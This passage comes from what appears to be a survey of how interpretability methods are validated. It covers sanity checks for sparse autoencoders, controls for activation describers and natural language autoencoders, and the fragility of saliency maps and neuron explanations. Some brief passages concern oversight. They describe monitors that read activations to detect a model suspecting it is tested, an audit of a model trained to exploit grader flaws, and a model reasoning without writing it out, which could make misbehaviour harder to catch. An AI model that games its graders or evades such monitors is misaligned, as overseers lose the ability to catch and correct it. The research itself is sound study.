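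The other hypothesis is that random layers make activations sparser. The test used artificial vectors built from 512 sparse features in 256 dimensions, along with Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance. SAEs needed much less activity to reconstruct the sparse data than to reconstruct the noise. Most of this difference disappeared after both had passed through a small random network with a ReLU, which suggests that the random network produces fairly sparse outputs whatever its input.

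They do not establish which effect matters more in language models. The second could help explain the good reconstruction scores, but it does not explain the good descriptions well. Any sparse structure that a random layer creates from noise is unrelated to the text, so a language model could not describe it in terms of words.

Karvonen, Sam Marks and other researchers accepted the results but thought the scoring procedure partly explained them, according to a commenter's summary of their replies in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. The high scores of single-token latents support that view. Heap and colleagues originally called their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They changed the title to one about the metrics, and they say that SAEs may still capture more from trained networks than from random ones.

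### High explained variance without the right features

Other studies had found that SAEs do worse than simpler tools on practical tasks. This led Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, to test whether the usual scores distinguish good SAEs from bad ones. They first created artificial data by drawing 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and adding up about 20 of them, with varying strengths, to make each data vector. They then trained SAEs with 3,200 latents, about 20 active at a time, and checked whether each true direction had a decoder vector with a cosine similarity to it above 0.8.

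In one version of the data, every feature was equally common. Three designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200. TopK found 99.9% of them, perhaps because its strict limit on active features for each vector leaves less room for alternative solutions.

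In the other version, the most common features appeared in about one vector in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. The low recovery is less surprising here than the 3 out of 3,200, because the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, so an SAE can explain much of the variance without finding any rare features.

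The features in these data activated independently of one another, unlike those in real networks. TopK also recovered features best on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark with correlated features. But its advantage did not carry over to real activations, where its random versions were about as competitive as those of the other designs.

### Freezing part of the SAE

In their tests on real activations, Korznikov and colleagues used a trained language model and restricted the SAE's training. Their baselines therefore test what training the SAE adds, whereas Heap and colleagues tested the effect of training the language model itself.

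In the frozen-decoder baseline, the decoder vectors stay at their random starting values and only the encoder learns. In the frozen-encoder baseline, the encoder's directions stay random and the SAE learns only the decoder and the activation thresholds. In the soft-frozen decoder baseline, the decoder can learn too, but each of its vectors must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. The team added this version after noticing that a JumpReLU SAE reached an explained variance of 0.80 in the first 5% of training, close to its final 0.86, while most of its decoder vectors had barely changed direction.

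The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active per token, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Each result is an average over three random seeds. "Matched" means the random vectors have the same covariance as real activations.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
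| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder, matched | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.562 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs. They cite baseline scores of 0.69 for sparse probing and 0.73 for causal editing, against 0.72 on both for trained SAEs. However, the sparse probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the causal editing score from the soft-frozen one, and no single baseline achieved both. The highest explained variance of any baseline, 0.79, also came from a soft-frozen decoder.

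### How random is a soft-frozen decoder?

A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees, which leaves plenty of room to learn. Suppose a decoder vector starts at right angles to some useful direction. If it turns towards that direction as far as the limit allows, it reaches a cosine of

√(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6.

A random vector in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given direction. A soft-frozen vector's cosine with its target can therefore be about 30 times what chance would give.

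Korznikov and colleagues argue that these SAEs cannot have learned meaningful directions, because the chance that any starting vector lies within a cosine of 0.8 of a given target is less than 10⁻³¹⁵. That calculation rules out an exact match with the target but not a cosine of 0.6. They also tried stricter limits. When vectors had to keep a cosine of at least 0.95 with their starting points, explained variance fell to 0.691 and causal editing to 0.681, while probing accuracy dropped only from 0.659 to 0.637. The scores held up fairly well, but a vector under this limit can still reach a cosine of 0.31 with the target, so the SAEs could have learned something.

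The fully frozen baselines are a cleaner test, and they fall further short of the fully trained SAEs. With JumpReLU, explained variance was 0.58 for the frozen decoder and about 0.60 for the frozen encoder, compared with 0.85 for the fully trained SAE. On causal editing, where an edit with no effect would score 0.5, the fully trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.72 and the two frozen decoders scored about 0.55 or 0.56.

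On layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on causal editing, so matching them there means little. One frozen SAE on Llama scored 0.485 even though it explained none of the variance and its probing accuracy was at chance.

The automated interpretability results also depend on which part of the SAE is frozen. The soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. But the descriptions are about when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, and the soft-frozen SAE has a fully trained encoder. With the encoder frozen instead, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

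The claim of a match is strongest for sparse probing with one latent, where the matched frozen decoder scored 0.19 above chance and the fully trained SAE scored 0.22. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. With five latents, the gap was larger, about 0.05.

They also tested whether fully trained SAEs scored significantly higher than the frozen ones, across two SAE designs, three layers and five kinds of baseline. The difference was significant in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 for sparse probing and 20 for causal editing. At a threshold of 0.05, chance alone would produce only one or two significant results in 30. The nonsignificant results don't show that the two kinds of SAE perform equally well, because three seeds are too few to detect a small difference.

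Fully trained SAEs usually do better than fully frozen ones, but often by less than one would expect if the scores measured how well an SAE had found the network's features. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the scores, not of SAEs in general, and recommend that anyone proposing a new design train the same baselines and report the gap on each score separately.

### Do SAEs with different seeds agree?

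If SAEs recovered a network's true features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They then matched the latents in each pair of SAEs one-to-one to maximize the average cosine similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

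SAEs with about 32,000 latents trained on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents, while SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in any one appeared in none of the others.

Some unshared latents were meaningful. Shared latents had better descriptions on average, but one unshared latent, for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, had a description score of 0.865 and a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with its partner in the other SAE. A single SAE therefore probably misses features that another would find.

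These figures are low for a method meant to list a network's features, but they are far above chance. Between two random dictionaries of the size used on Pythia, a latent's closest partner would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.15. However, *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that when compute is limited, reconstruction can appear to have stopped improving while the similarity between SAE decoders is still within 1.5% of that of random dictionaries.

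Agreement between seeds is also evidence against the idea that SAE training barely moves the decoder vectors. Two random starting vectors are almost at right angles. If each kept a cosine of 0.8 with its starting value and otherwise turned towards the same feature, the cosine between them would be only about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Latents with a cosine of 0.7 between seeds have almost certainly moved further than the soft-frozen limit allows, although Paulo and Belrose studied different models from Korznikov and colleagues.

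The earlier paper *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) describes SAE training as robust to the seed. Paulo and Belrose attribute the difference from their own results to that paper's smaller dictionaries and older ReLU design, which they also found to be more consistent.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that latent's own. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs had a match and unstable if at most 5% did. The table compares several SAE designs, each with 16,384 latents.

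| Design | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |

The ReLU SAE was the most consistent but reconstructed the activations least accurately, so consistency alone is a poor basis for choosing a design. More training helped the TopK SAE only up to a point, and about 8% of its latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

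Removing stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-word predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents. They did this to make the comparison fair, because unstable latents were active less than half as often as stable ones. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable ones.

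Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared with another seed, but together they spanned much the same region of activation space each time, so they are not just noise. This could happen when several features lie in one plane, because an SAE can describe the plane with many different sets of directions. In an artificial test, the team placed 80 features in general positions in 32 dimensions and 20 more in a single plane. SAEs found the 80 almost every time, while the latents for the other 20 had only about a one-in-four chance of reappearing with another seed. The test shows that this explanation is possible, but not that it accounts for every unstable latent in GPT-2.

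Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply, and most latents were unstable, across a wide range of cosine thresholds. Agreement between seeds therefore distinguished the trained network from the random one, even though SAEs on the random network could get high automated interpretability scores.

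## Written descriptions tested with the activations withheld or changed

To score SAE latents automatically, researchers test each written description on new passages. Newer methods have a language model describe a whole activation vector without first splitting it into latents. The model is fluent and knows a lot about the world, so it can write a sensible description even when it has learned little from the vector. To find out how much it has learned, researchers withhold the activations, change them, or check what the description predicts.

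### How the describers work

In Patchscopes, a researcher takes one token's activation from the network under study (the target) and inserts it into a second model (the describer) while the describer processes a prompt such as "The name of the city is". The describer's completion is the description. The describer is often another copy of the target, in which case it needs no training.

Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the describer to answer questions about a conversation using the target's activations. Researchers give the target an instruction, for example to talk about paradoxes in quantum mechanics, and record its activations during the conversation that follows. Because they know the instruction, they can write questions about the conversation and supply the answers. The describer receives the activations and a question, and training adjusts its weights to make the known answer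 more likely.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no questions or answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a describer to turn an activation h into a short text and a reconstructor to produce an estimate ĥ of the activation from that text alone.

Both models start as copies of the target, and the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study. An untrained describer writes nonsense, so the team first trained both models on guesses written by Claude Opus 4.5. They cut passages off at random points, recorded the last token's activation, and had Claude guess what a language model would be thinking about at that point. The describer learned to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the guesses.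 This initial training brought explained variance to about 0.3–0.4.

In the main phase, each description receives the reward −‖h − ĥ‖². Reinforcement learning makes descriptions with higher rewards more likely, while the reconstructor learns to reduce the same error. A penalty keeps the describer close to the style it had after the warm start, because otherwise unreadable text could earn a high reward as long as the reconstructor could decode it. The finished NLAs for three Claude models reached an explained variance of 0.6–0.8.

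### Giving the describer text instead of activations

Suppose the target is given a text about the United States, and the describer answers "the dollar" when asked about the currency. The target may have retrieved that fact, or the describer may have recovered the words "United States" from the activation and supplied the dollar from what it learned in training. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls recovering the input in this way "text inversion" and describes it as the usual objection to these methods.

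Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this on six kinds of factual question from earlier evaluations, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. The same model was both target and describer. For the control, they gave it the original text and the question but no activations. They counted an output as correct if the right answer appeared in its first 20 tokens. The table gives average accuracy over the six kinds of question.

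| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Neither method beat the control on average. With Llama, LIT did significantly better than the control on athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76) and playing positions (0.66 against 0.59). This may be because LIT was trained to answer briefly, while a wordier model can run out of tokens before it reaches the answer.

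LIT was not given the text, so it must have got some information from the activations. To test whether the input words would be enough, Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct the text from layer 15's activations, then gave the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama without any activations. The Llama also averaged 0.64. These questions therefore cannot show whether a describer gets any information from the activations beyond the input.

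A better test uses facts that only the target was trained on. Li and colleagues invented people and fine-tuned the target on their biographies and interviews with them. In one version, attributes such as country and favourite food matched the associations of each person's name. In another, they shuffled the attributes, and in a third, they made up both names and attributes. The table gives accuracy for Llama, averaged over six attributes.

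| Facts the target learned | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the name | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Made up | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LIT named the right country 72% of the time when the country matched the name, but only 3% of the time after the facts were shuffled. Even when the target model had learned the shuffled facts, the describer's answers agreed more with the original facts. Most of Patchscopes' score of 0.12 comes from sports and board games, which have few possible answers. The method also gets one attempt for each layer of the describer.

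The zeros might be only because the describer had never been trained on the made-up names and words. Li and colleagues therefore trained the describer, as well as the target, on a larger made-up dataset, and LIT averaged 0.24, about the same as a linear probe on the target's activations. But when they paired this describer with a target that had learned none of the facts, LIT averaged 0.27. They conclude that describers may report their own knowledge instead of the target's. Guessing could explain part of both scores, since each attribute had at most ten possible answers.

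Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, compared an NLA for Qwen3-8B with a text-only control. They asked Qwen for the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book, and the native language of an essay's writer. They gave it either the text or the NLA's descriptions of four to eight activations from the text. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 wordings they tried.

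The NLA revealed information that Qwen could not reliably report from the text. But Qwen may not have worked out, for example, the book's period. Its activations might only have preserved traces of old-fashioned wording, from which the describer inferred the period. Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone.

### Changing the activation

Swapping in an activation from another input can catch a describer whose output depends on its prompt and not on the activation. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) uses this check on a method that ranks candidate phrases. It keeps the candidates the same and swaps the activation, which should change the ranking. But a swap cannot detect text inversion, because the new activation also carries traces of the text it came from. Detecting inversion requires changing the activation while keeping the text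 the same.

One way to change the activations is to add a vector for a concept to them, as Bazzani and Mossing did for 58 concepts at layer 12 of Qwen. The NLA could name injected concepts, and it did so more reliably from activations at layers 12 and 18 than from those at layer 24, where they had trained it. Text inversion doesn't explain this result, because they added the concepts to the activations and not to the text.

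*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses a related design that combines the activations of three words into an analogy whose answer is a fourth word. One control keeps only the analogies for which a description of the third word's activation alone never mentions the answer, so any success on them must come from more than the third word.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* provides a less artificial test by applying existing describers to 12 models fine-tuned to hint at a word, such as "moon", without saying it. The descriptions stated the word at 14% to 27% of positions. The describers could not have copied the word, because the models never said it, but they might have guessed it from the hints. Ruling that out would require comparing them with a model that reads only the hints.

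A target with random weights would be another useful control. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, by Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld, cites Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test as a precedent for checking NLAs but doesn't run one. The describer normally starts as a copy of the target, and an untrained copy cannot write English, so researchers would have to start the describer from a trained model instead. The describer might still name words in the input, because random networks can give each word a consistent vector. This consistency was apparently enough for SAE latents to get good descriptions.

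### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can identify an activation without explaining what it does. In their example, a description contains two claims, that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first. In that case, deleting the claim about bad news would not change the score, and neither would replacing it with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class. Even when such a claim affects the reconstruction, the score depends on where the wording moves the vector, not on whether the claim is true.

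An experiment in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* supports part of this argument. The experimenters trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, one with the usual warm start and one for which they told Claude to make only false statements about each passage. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the NLAs' claims against the text, giving partial credit for partly true claims.

| | Usual warm start | False warm start |
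|---|---|---|
| Explained variance after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Explained variance after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Truth of claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Truth of claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA with the false start eventually rebuilt activations almost as well as the normal one, though nearly all its claims were false. Reinforcement learning also made the normal NLA's claims less accurate while improving its reconstructions.

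The false descriptions still contained useful clues. Claude almost always quoted the end of the passage correctly, and the details it invented tended to stay close to the passage's theme. An NLA trained using only the last paragraph of Claude's guesses, which covers the final token, reached an explained variance of 0.67. A few correct words may therefore be enough to get most of the score.

Another test added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to the end of every warm-start description. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence within 100 iterations, presumably because it was the same for every activation and took up space without helping the reconstructor. Training on reconstruction can therefore remove text unrelated to the activation while keeping false text that varies with it.

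These experiments used a small model. For Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6, a higher share of claims were true, although its explained variance was lower, at 0.61. About 64% of its claims about a passage's theme were true, compared with 24% about details. The experiments checked only claims about the text, so they do not measure how often an NLA is wrong about what the model is thinking.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a connection between a claim's truth and its effect on reconstruction by deleting claims one at a time. Deleting true claims about the text worsened reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the passage worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. They considered the reconstructor only a weak check on individual claims. Šekrst and Geld think these differences reflect how close the claims are to the topic, since true claims are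 usually the closest.

The developers also tested whether the describer and reconstructor used a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French reduced explained variance only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on their ordinary meaning. This suggests that the descriptions can be read as normal text, but it doesn't show that they are true, because the reconstructor could also rely on the ordinary meaning of a false sentence.

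Bazzani and Mossing found that better reconstruction did not always make descriptions more useful. Scores on all their evaluations improved during the first 100 iterations of reinforcement learning. After that, descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period or the technique behind a mathematical answer, even as reconstruction kept improving. A short extra phase that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones made checkable claims more accurate. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also assesses faithfulness claim by claim, instead of giving the whole description one score.

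### Predicting the effect of an intervention

A description of what an activation does should predict what happens when someone changes it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They edited the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and took the difference Δ between the two vectors. They then changed the model's activation to

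h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength of the change. When α was large enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house". The intervention worked only about half the time, and it might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely.

Another experiment avoided that problem. The team asked Opus for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus almost always gave an even one. They rewrote the NLA's description to include a penalty for even numbers, then steered Opus with the resulting vector. Opus gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it with a random vector. But the original behaviour was fragile, and they could not reproduce it in the public version of the model.

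Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited words changed the model's behaviour, but don't think this confirms the description. The vector may have worked like a new instruction that even numbers are penalised. In that case, the activation affects the choice, but it might represent a belief, an instruction or a leaning towards certain answers. They propose a procedure, which they have not run, for testing a sample of claims about what activations do. Researchers would edit each claim, and if the edit didn't change the reconstruction, the claim would count as unverified. Otherwise, they would steer the model with the difference between the original and edited reconstructions and compare its behaviour with what the claim predicts.

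The developers' most extensive validation concerned whether Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They described 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response if any description showed this suspicion. They flagged 4% of ordinary coding conversations, and more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never stated the suspicion. More realistic prompts lowered the rate or left it unchanged. Steering the model towards or away from the idea of being tested changed the rate in the expected direction.

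Šekrst and Geld object that the NLA might be detecting artificial-looking prompts, which would produce the same pattern. This could plausibly explain the difference between evaluations and ordinary conversations. It explains the steering results less well, because the steering vector came from comparing matched prompts with and without the announcement of a test. Even so, a model could represent the idea of a test without believing it was being tested.

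Stronger confirmation came from training data, which could be checked without the NLA. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began. These descriptions led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect that the training data contained prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language, and they later found such examples.

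NLAs have done less well at predicting what a model would do if its prompt were different. Bazzani and Mossing marked a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and asked a judge to decide from the NLA's description whether the mark had caused Qwen's wrong answer. They established whether it had by removing the mark and asking Qwen again. Performance did not improve after the first 100 iterations, and their changes to the NLA did not help. They also cite work by Karvonen and colleagues, in which NLAs and other tools that read activations did not improve on the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour.

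The describer's knowledge can help in an audit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in its grading system. Agents with an NLA could identify the cause without access to the training data. The NLA had started as a copy of that model, so the describer may have supplied the answer from its own weights. Such an answer would still reveal something the model had learned, but it wouldn't show that the model was using that knowledge when it produced the activation.

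Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which could make misbehaviour harder to catch from a model's outputs. Anthropic's interpretability team therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations directly. Lindsey adds that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which a reconstruction score cannot confirm.

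## Counterexamples to what seems obvious about an explanation

Even after an explanation passes a control, people can draw the wrong conclusion from it. They might conclude, for example, that the highlighted words decided the answer or that a neuron detects song titles. These conclusions rest on assumptions that seem so obvious that people rarely state them. Researchers can test an assumption by stating it and constructing an input or a network for which it is false. If the method still produces an ordinary-looking explanation, a reader couldn't tell from it that the conclusion is wrong.

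Randomising the weights would not expose most of these mistakes, because they occur in trained networks whose weights do affect the explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats results from random networks as one kind of "interpretability illusion", an explanation that looks valid but does not reflect the network's computation.

### Shifting the input

Software may store black and white pixels as 0 and 1, or as −1 and 0. A network can work equally well with either, so its explanations should not depend on the choice. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, named this requirement input invariance and showed that several attribution methods violate it.

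Consider a single linear unit with output w·x + b. Add a constant vector m to every input, and change the bias from b to b − w·m. The output stays the same:

w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b.

The gradient is still w, but Gradient × Input multiplies each weight by the stored pixel value, so its map changes. Suppose the weights are (2, 3), the bias is 0, and the image has a white pixel followed by a black one, stored as (1, 0). The output is 2 and the map is (2, 0), which attributes the output entirely to the white pixel. If the same image is stored as (0, −1), a bias of 5 keeps the output at 2, but the map becomes (0, −3), which makes the black pixel seem to be the only one that matters.

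Kindermans and colleagues ran the same test on a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units that classified MNIST digits with 98.3% accuracy. They shifted every image, either by lowering each pixel by 1 or by adding a chequered pattern, and made a second network by adjusting the first layer's biases to compensate for the shift.

| Method | Map after lowering every pixel by 1 | Map after adding a chequered pattern |
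|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Same | Same |
| Gradient × Input | Different | Different |
| Integrated Gradients, all-zero reference | Different | Different |
| Integrated Gradients, black reference | Same | Different |
| LRP | Different | Different |
| PatternAttribution | Same | Same |

The black reference fills an image with the lowest pixel value in the data. When every pixel drops by 1, the reference also drops by 1, so the difference x − x̄ stays the same. The chequered pattern changes only some pixels while the reference remains uniform, so the pattern appears in the map. PatternAttribution avoids both problems because it derives its reference from the covariance between the inputs and a unit's output, and adding a constant does not affect that covariance.

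A carefully chosen shift can make Gradient × Input display any picture s for a particular image x. Wherever the gradient is not zero, the required shift is

m = s / ∇f(x) − x,

with the division done pixel by pixel. Kindermans and colleagues used a hand-drawn cat as the picture for one of the digits.

Each map can be defended as correct relative to its reference. In the two-pixel example, an all-zero input means a black image in the first encoding and a white image in the second. An all-white image gives an output of 5, and turning the second pixel black lowers it by 3, as the second map indicates. But a reader who does not know how the software stored the image cannot tell whether the map's reference is a black image or a white one. Kindermans and colleagues add that mistakes are harder to spot for audio and text, where looking at the map may not help. They suggest normalising the data first,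 which fixes some methods for this kind of shift but not for every transformation.

Guided Backpropagation also passed the test with pixels lowered by 1, although its maps barely respond to randomised weights.

### Different maps for the same prediction

If a saliency map highlights a bird's wing in one photograph and the sky in another, people tend to conclude that the network based its two answers on different things. By the same reasoning, two nearly identical photographs that get the same answer should have similar maps. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) argues that an explanation is valid around an input only if it stays roughly constant for nearby inputs.

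Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, constructed pairs of images that look the same and get the same label but have different importance maps. They altered a photograph in small steps, each chosen to move importance away from the pixels that had ranked highest without changing the predicted label. As *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) describes, the changes were imperceptible, but the maps shifted to features that people would not consider important. This happened with the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which scores pixels by comparing the network's activations with those for a reference image.

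Dombrowski and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, chose the final map in advance. They searched for an altered image x′ that minimises

‖h(x′) − h_target‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²,

where h is the attribution map, g is the network's output and γ sets how strongly to preserve that output. The second term keeps the scores for all the classes close to their original values, which is stricter than keeping the label. The target could be the map of an unrelated photograph.

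A tiny change in the input to max(x₁, x₂) can shift all the importance from one feature to the other. When the input changes from (1.001, 1) to (1, 1.001), the output stays at 1.001, but the gradient changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Integrated Gradients with a zero reference also changes, from (1.001, 0) to (0, 1.001), because the feature that is larger at the input is larger all along the path from the reference.

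Deep networks offer many more directions for such changes. An ordinary adversarial attack pushes an image across the boundary between two classes, whereas an attack on the explanation can move it along the boundary. Ghorbani and colleagues measured the angle between the direction that changed the map fastest and the one that changed the prediction fastest for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They found that the two could be at right angles, so a network whose predictions resist change may still have maps that are easy to change.

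The maps can still be correct. Both gradients of max(x₁, x₂) are exact, and a map that stayed constant between the two points would describe the function less accurately. Stability can therefore conflict with faithfulness when the network itself changes abruptly. Dombrowski and colleagues attributed this instability to the curvature of the network's output surface. They made maps harder to manipulate by replacing ReLU with a smoother function, but a map computed that way describes a smoothed version of the network. The examples do show that a different map does not necessarily mean a meaningful difference in the network's reasons. In the toy function, the two inputs were almost tied, and neither map shows that.

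### A neuron's strongest examples

To find out what a neuron detects, researchers often run a large collection of text through the network and read the passages that activate the neuron most. If those passages share a theme, that theme may seem to be what the neuron detects. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to four datasets containing 624,712 sentences in total. Its "neurons" were the 768 entries in BERT's final-layer vector for a special token that represents the whole sentence.

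The sentences that most activated neuron 221 in a set of questions from the website Quora were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, the most activating sentences reported events and began with a date. In novels, they described people taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each dataset suggested a clear meaning for the neuron but gave no hint of the other two meanings.

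The team then had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether the sentences were strongly activating or random. Some of the strongly activating sets came from neurons and others from random directions in the same 768-dimensional space.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets examined | Both annotators found a pattern | Average sentences fitting the pattern |
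|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 6.8 |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 6.9 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 5.1 |

Random sentences rarely had the patterns, so the annotators were not imagining them. But random directions had them as often as neurons did, so finding a pattern is not evidence that an individual neuron has a special meaning. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

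Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to how BERT represents sentences. Similar sentences have similar vectors, and each dataset occupies its own region of the space. Whichever direction a researcher chooses, the sentences farthest along it in one dataset are likely to be close together, so they tend to share a theme. In another dataset, the sentences farthest along the same direction are in a different part of the space and have a different theme.

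Some meanings did extend across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether particular words became steadily more common, or steadily less common, as a neuron's activation rose. This happened for 27.0% of the neuron–word pairs in the novels and 22.7% in the question-answering passages. In 7.4% of pairs it happened in both datasets, and in 5.9% the two trends also ran in the same direction. If the trends in the two datasets were unrelated, only about 3% of pairs would match in this way. Most trends still seem to be local to one dataset, and the team recommends testing any proposed meaning on several.

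### The 2026 case for understandable neurons

Results like these helped persuade researchers to give up on single neurons and train SAEs instead. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that this was largely a mistake. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood.

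These neurons are hidden units in a transformer's MLP layers, which expand each token's vector into a longer list of numbers and then compress it again. The network applies a nonlinear function to each hidden unit separately, which may make single units more likely to acquire a meaning during training. There is less reason to expect this of the entries of BERT's final vector, which Bolukbasi and colleagues studied. Their 2021 result therefore does not refute the 2026 claim, but it still implies that the evidence should cover several kinds of text and that neurons should do better than random directions.

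Cammarata's percentages are weak evidence by that standard, because they depend on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata regards this as one idea branching out. The neuron's training history supports that reading, but someone who sees only the final examples could invent a connection between almost any two of them. A fairer test would have judges apply a fixed rule to neurons and random directions without knowing which was which. Cammarata also cautions that the share changes with how many weak activations an auditor includes, and presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

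The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), offers evidence that depends less on judgement. AI agents experimented on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and wrote a description of each. Using these descriptions, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because even a roughly correct description would exclude most random text. A harder test would use passages on the same topic that do not activate the neuron.

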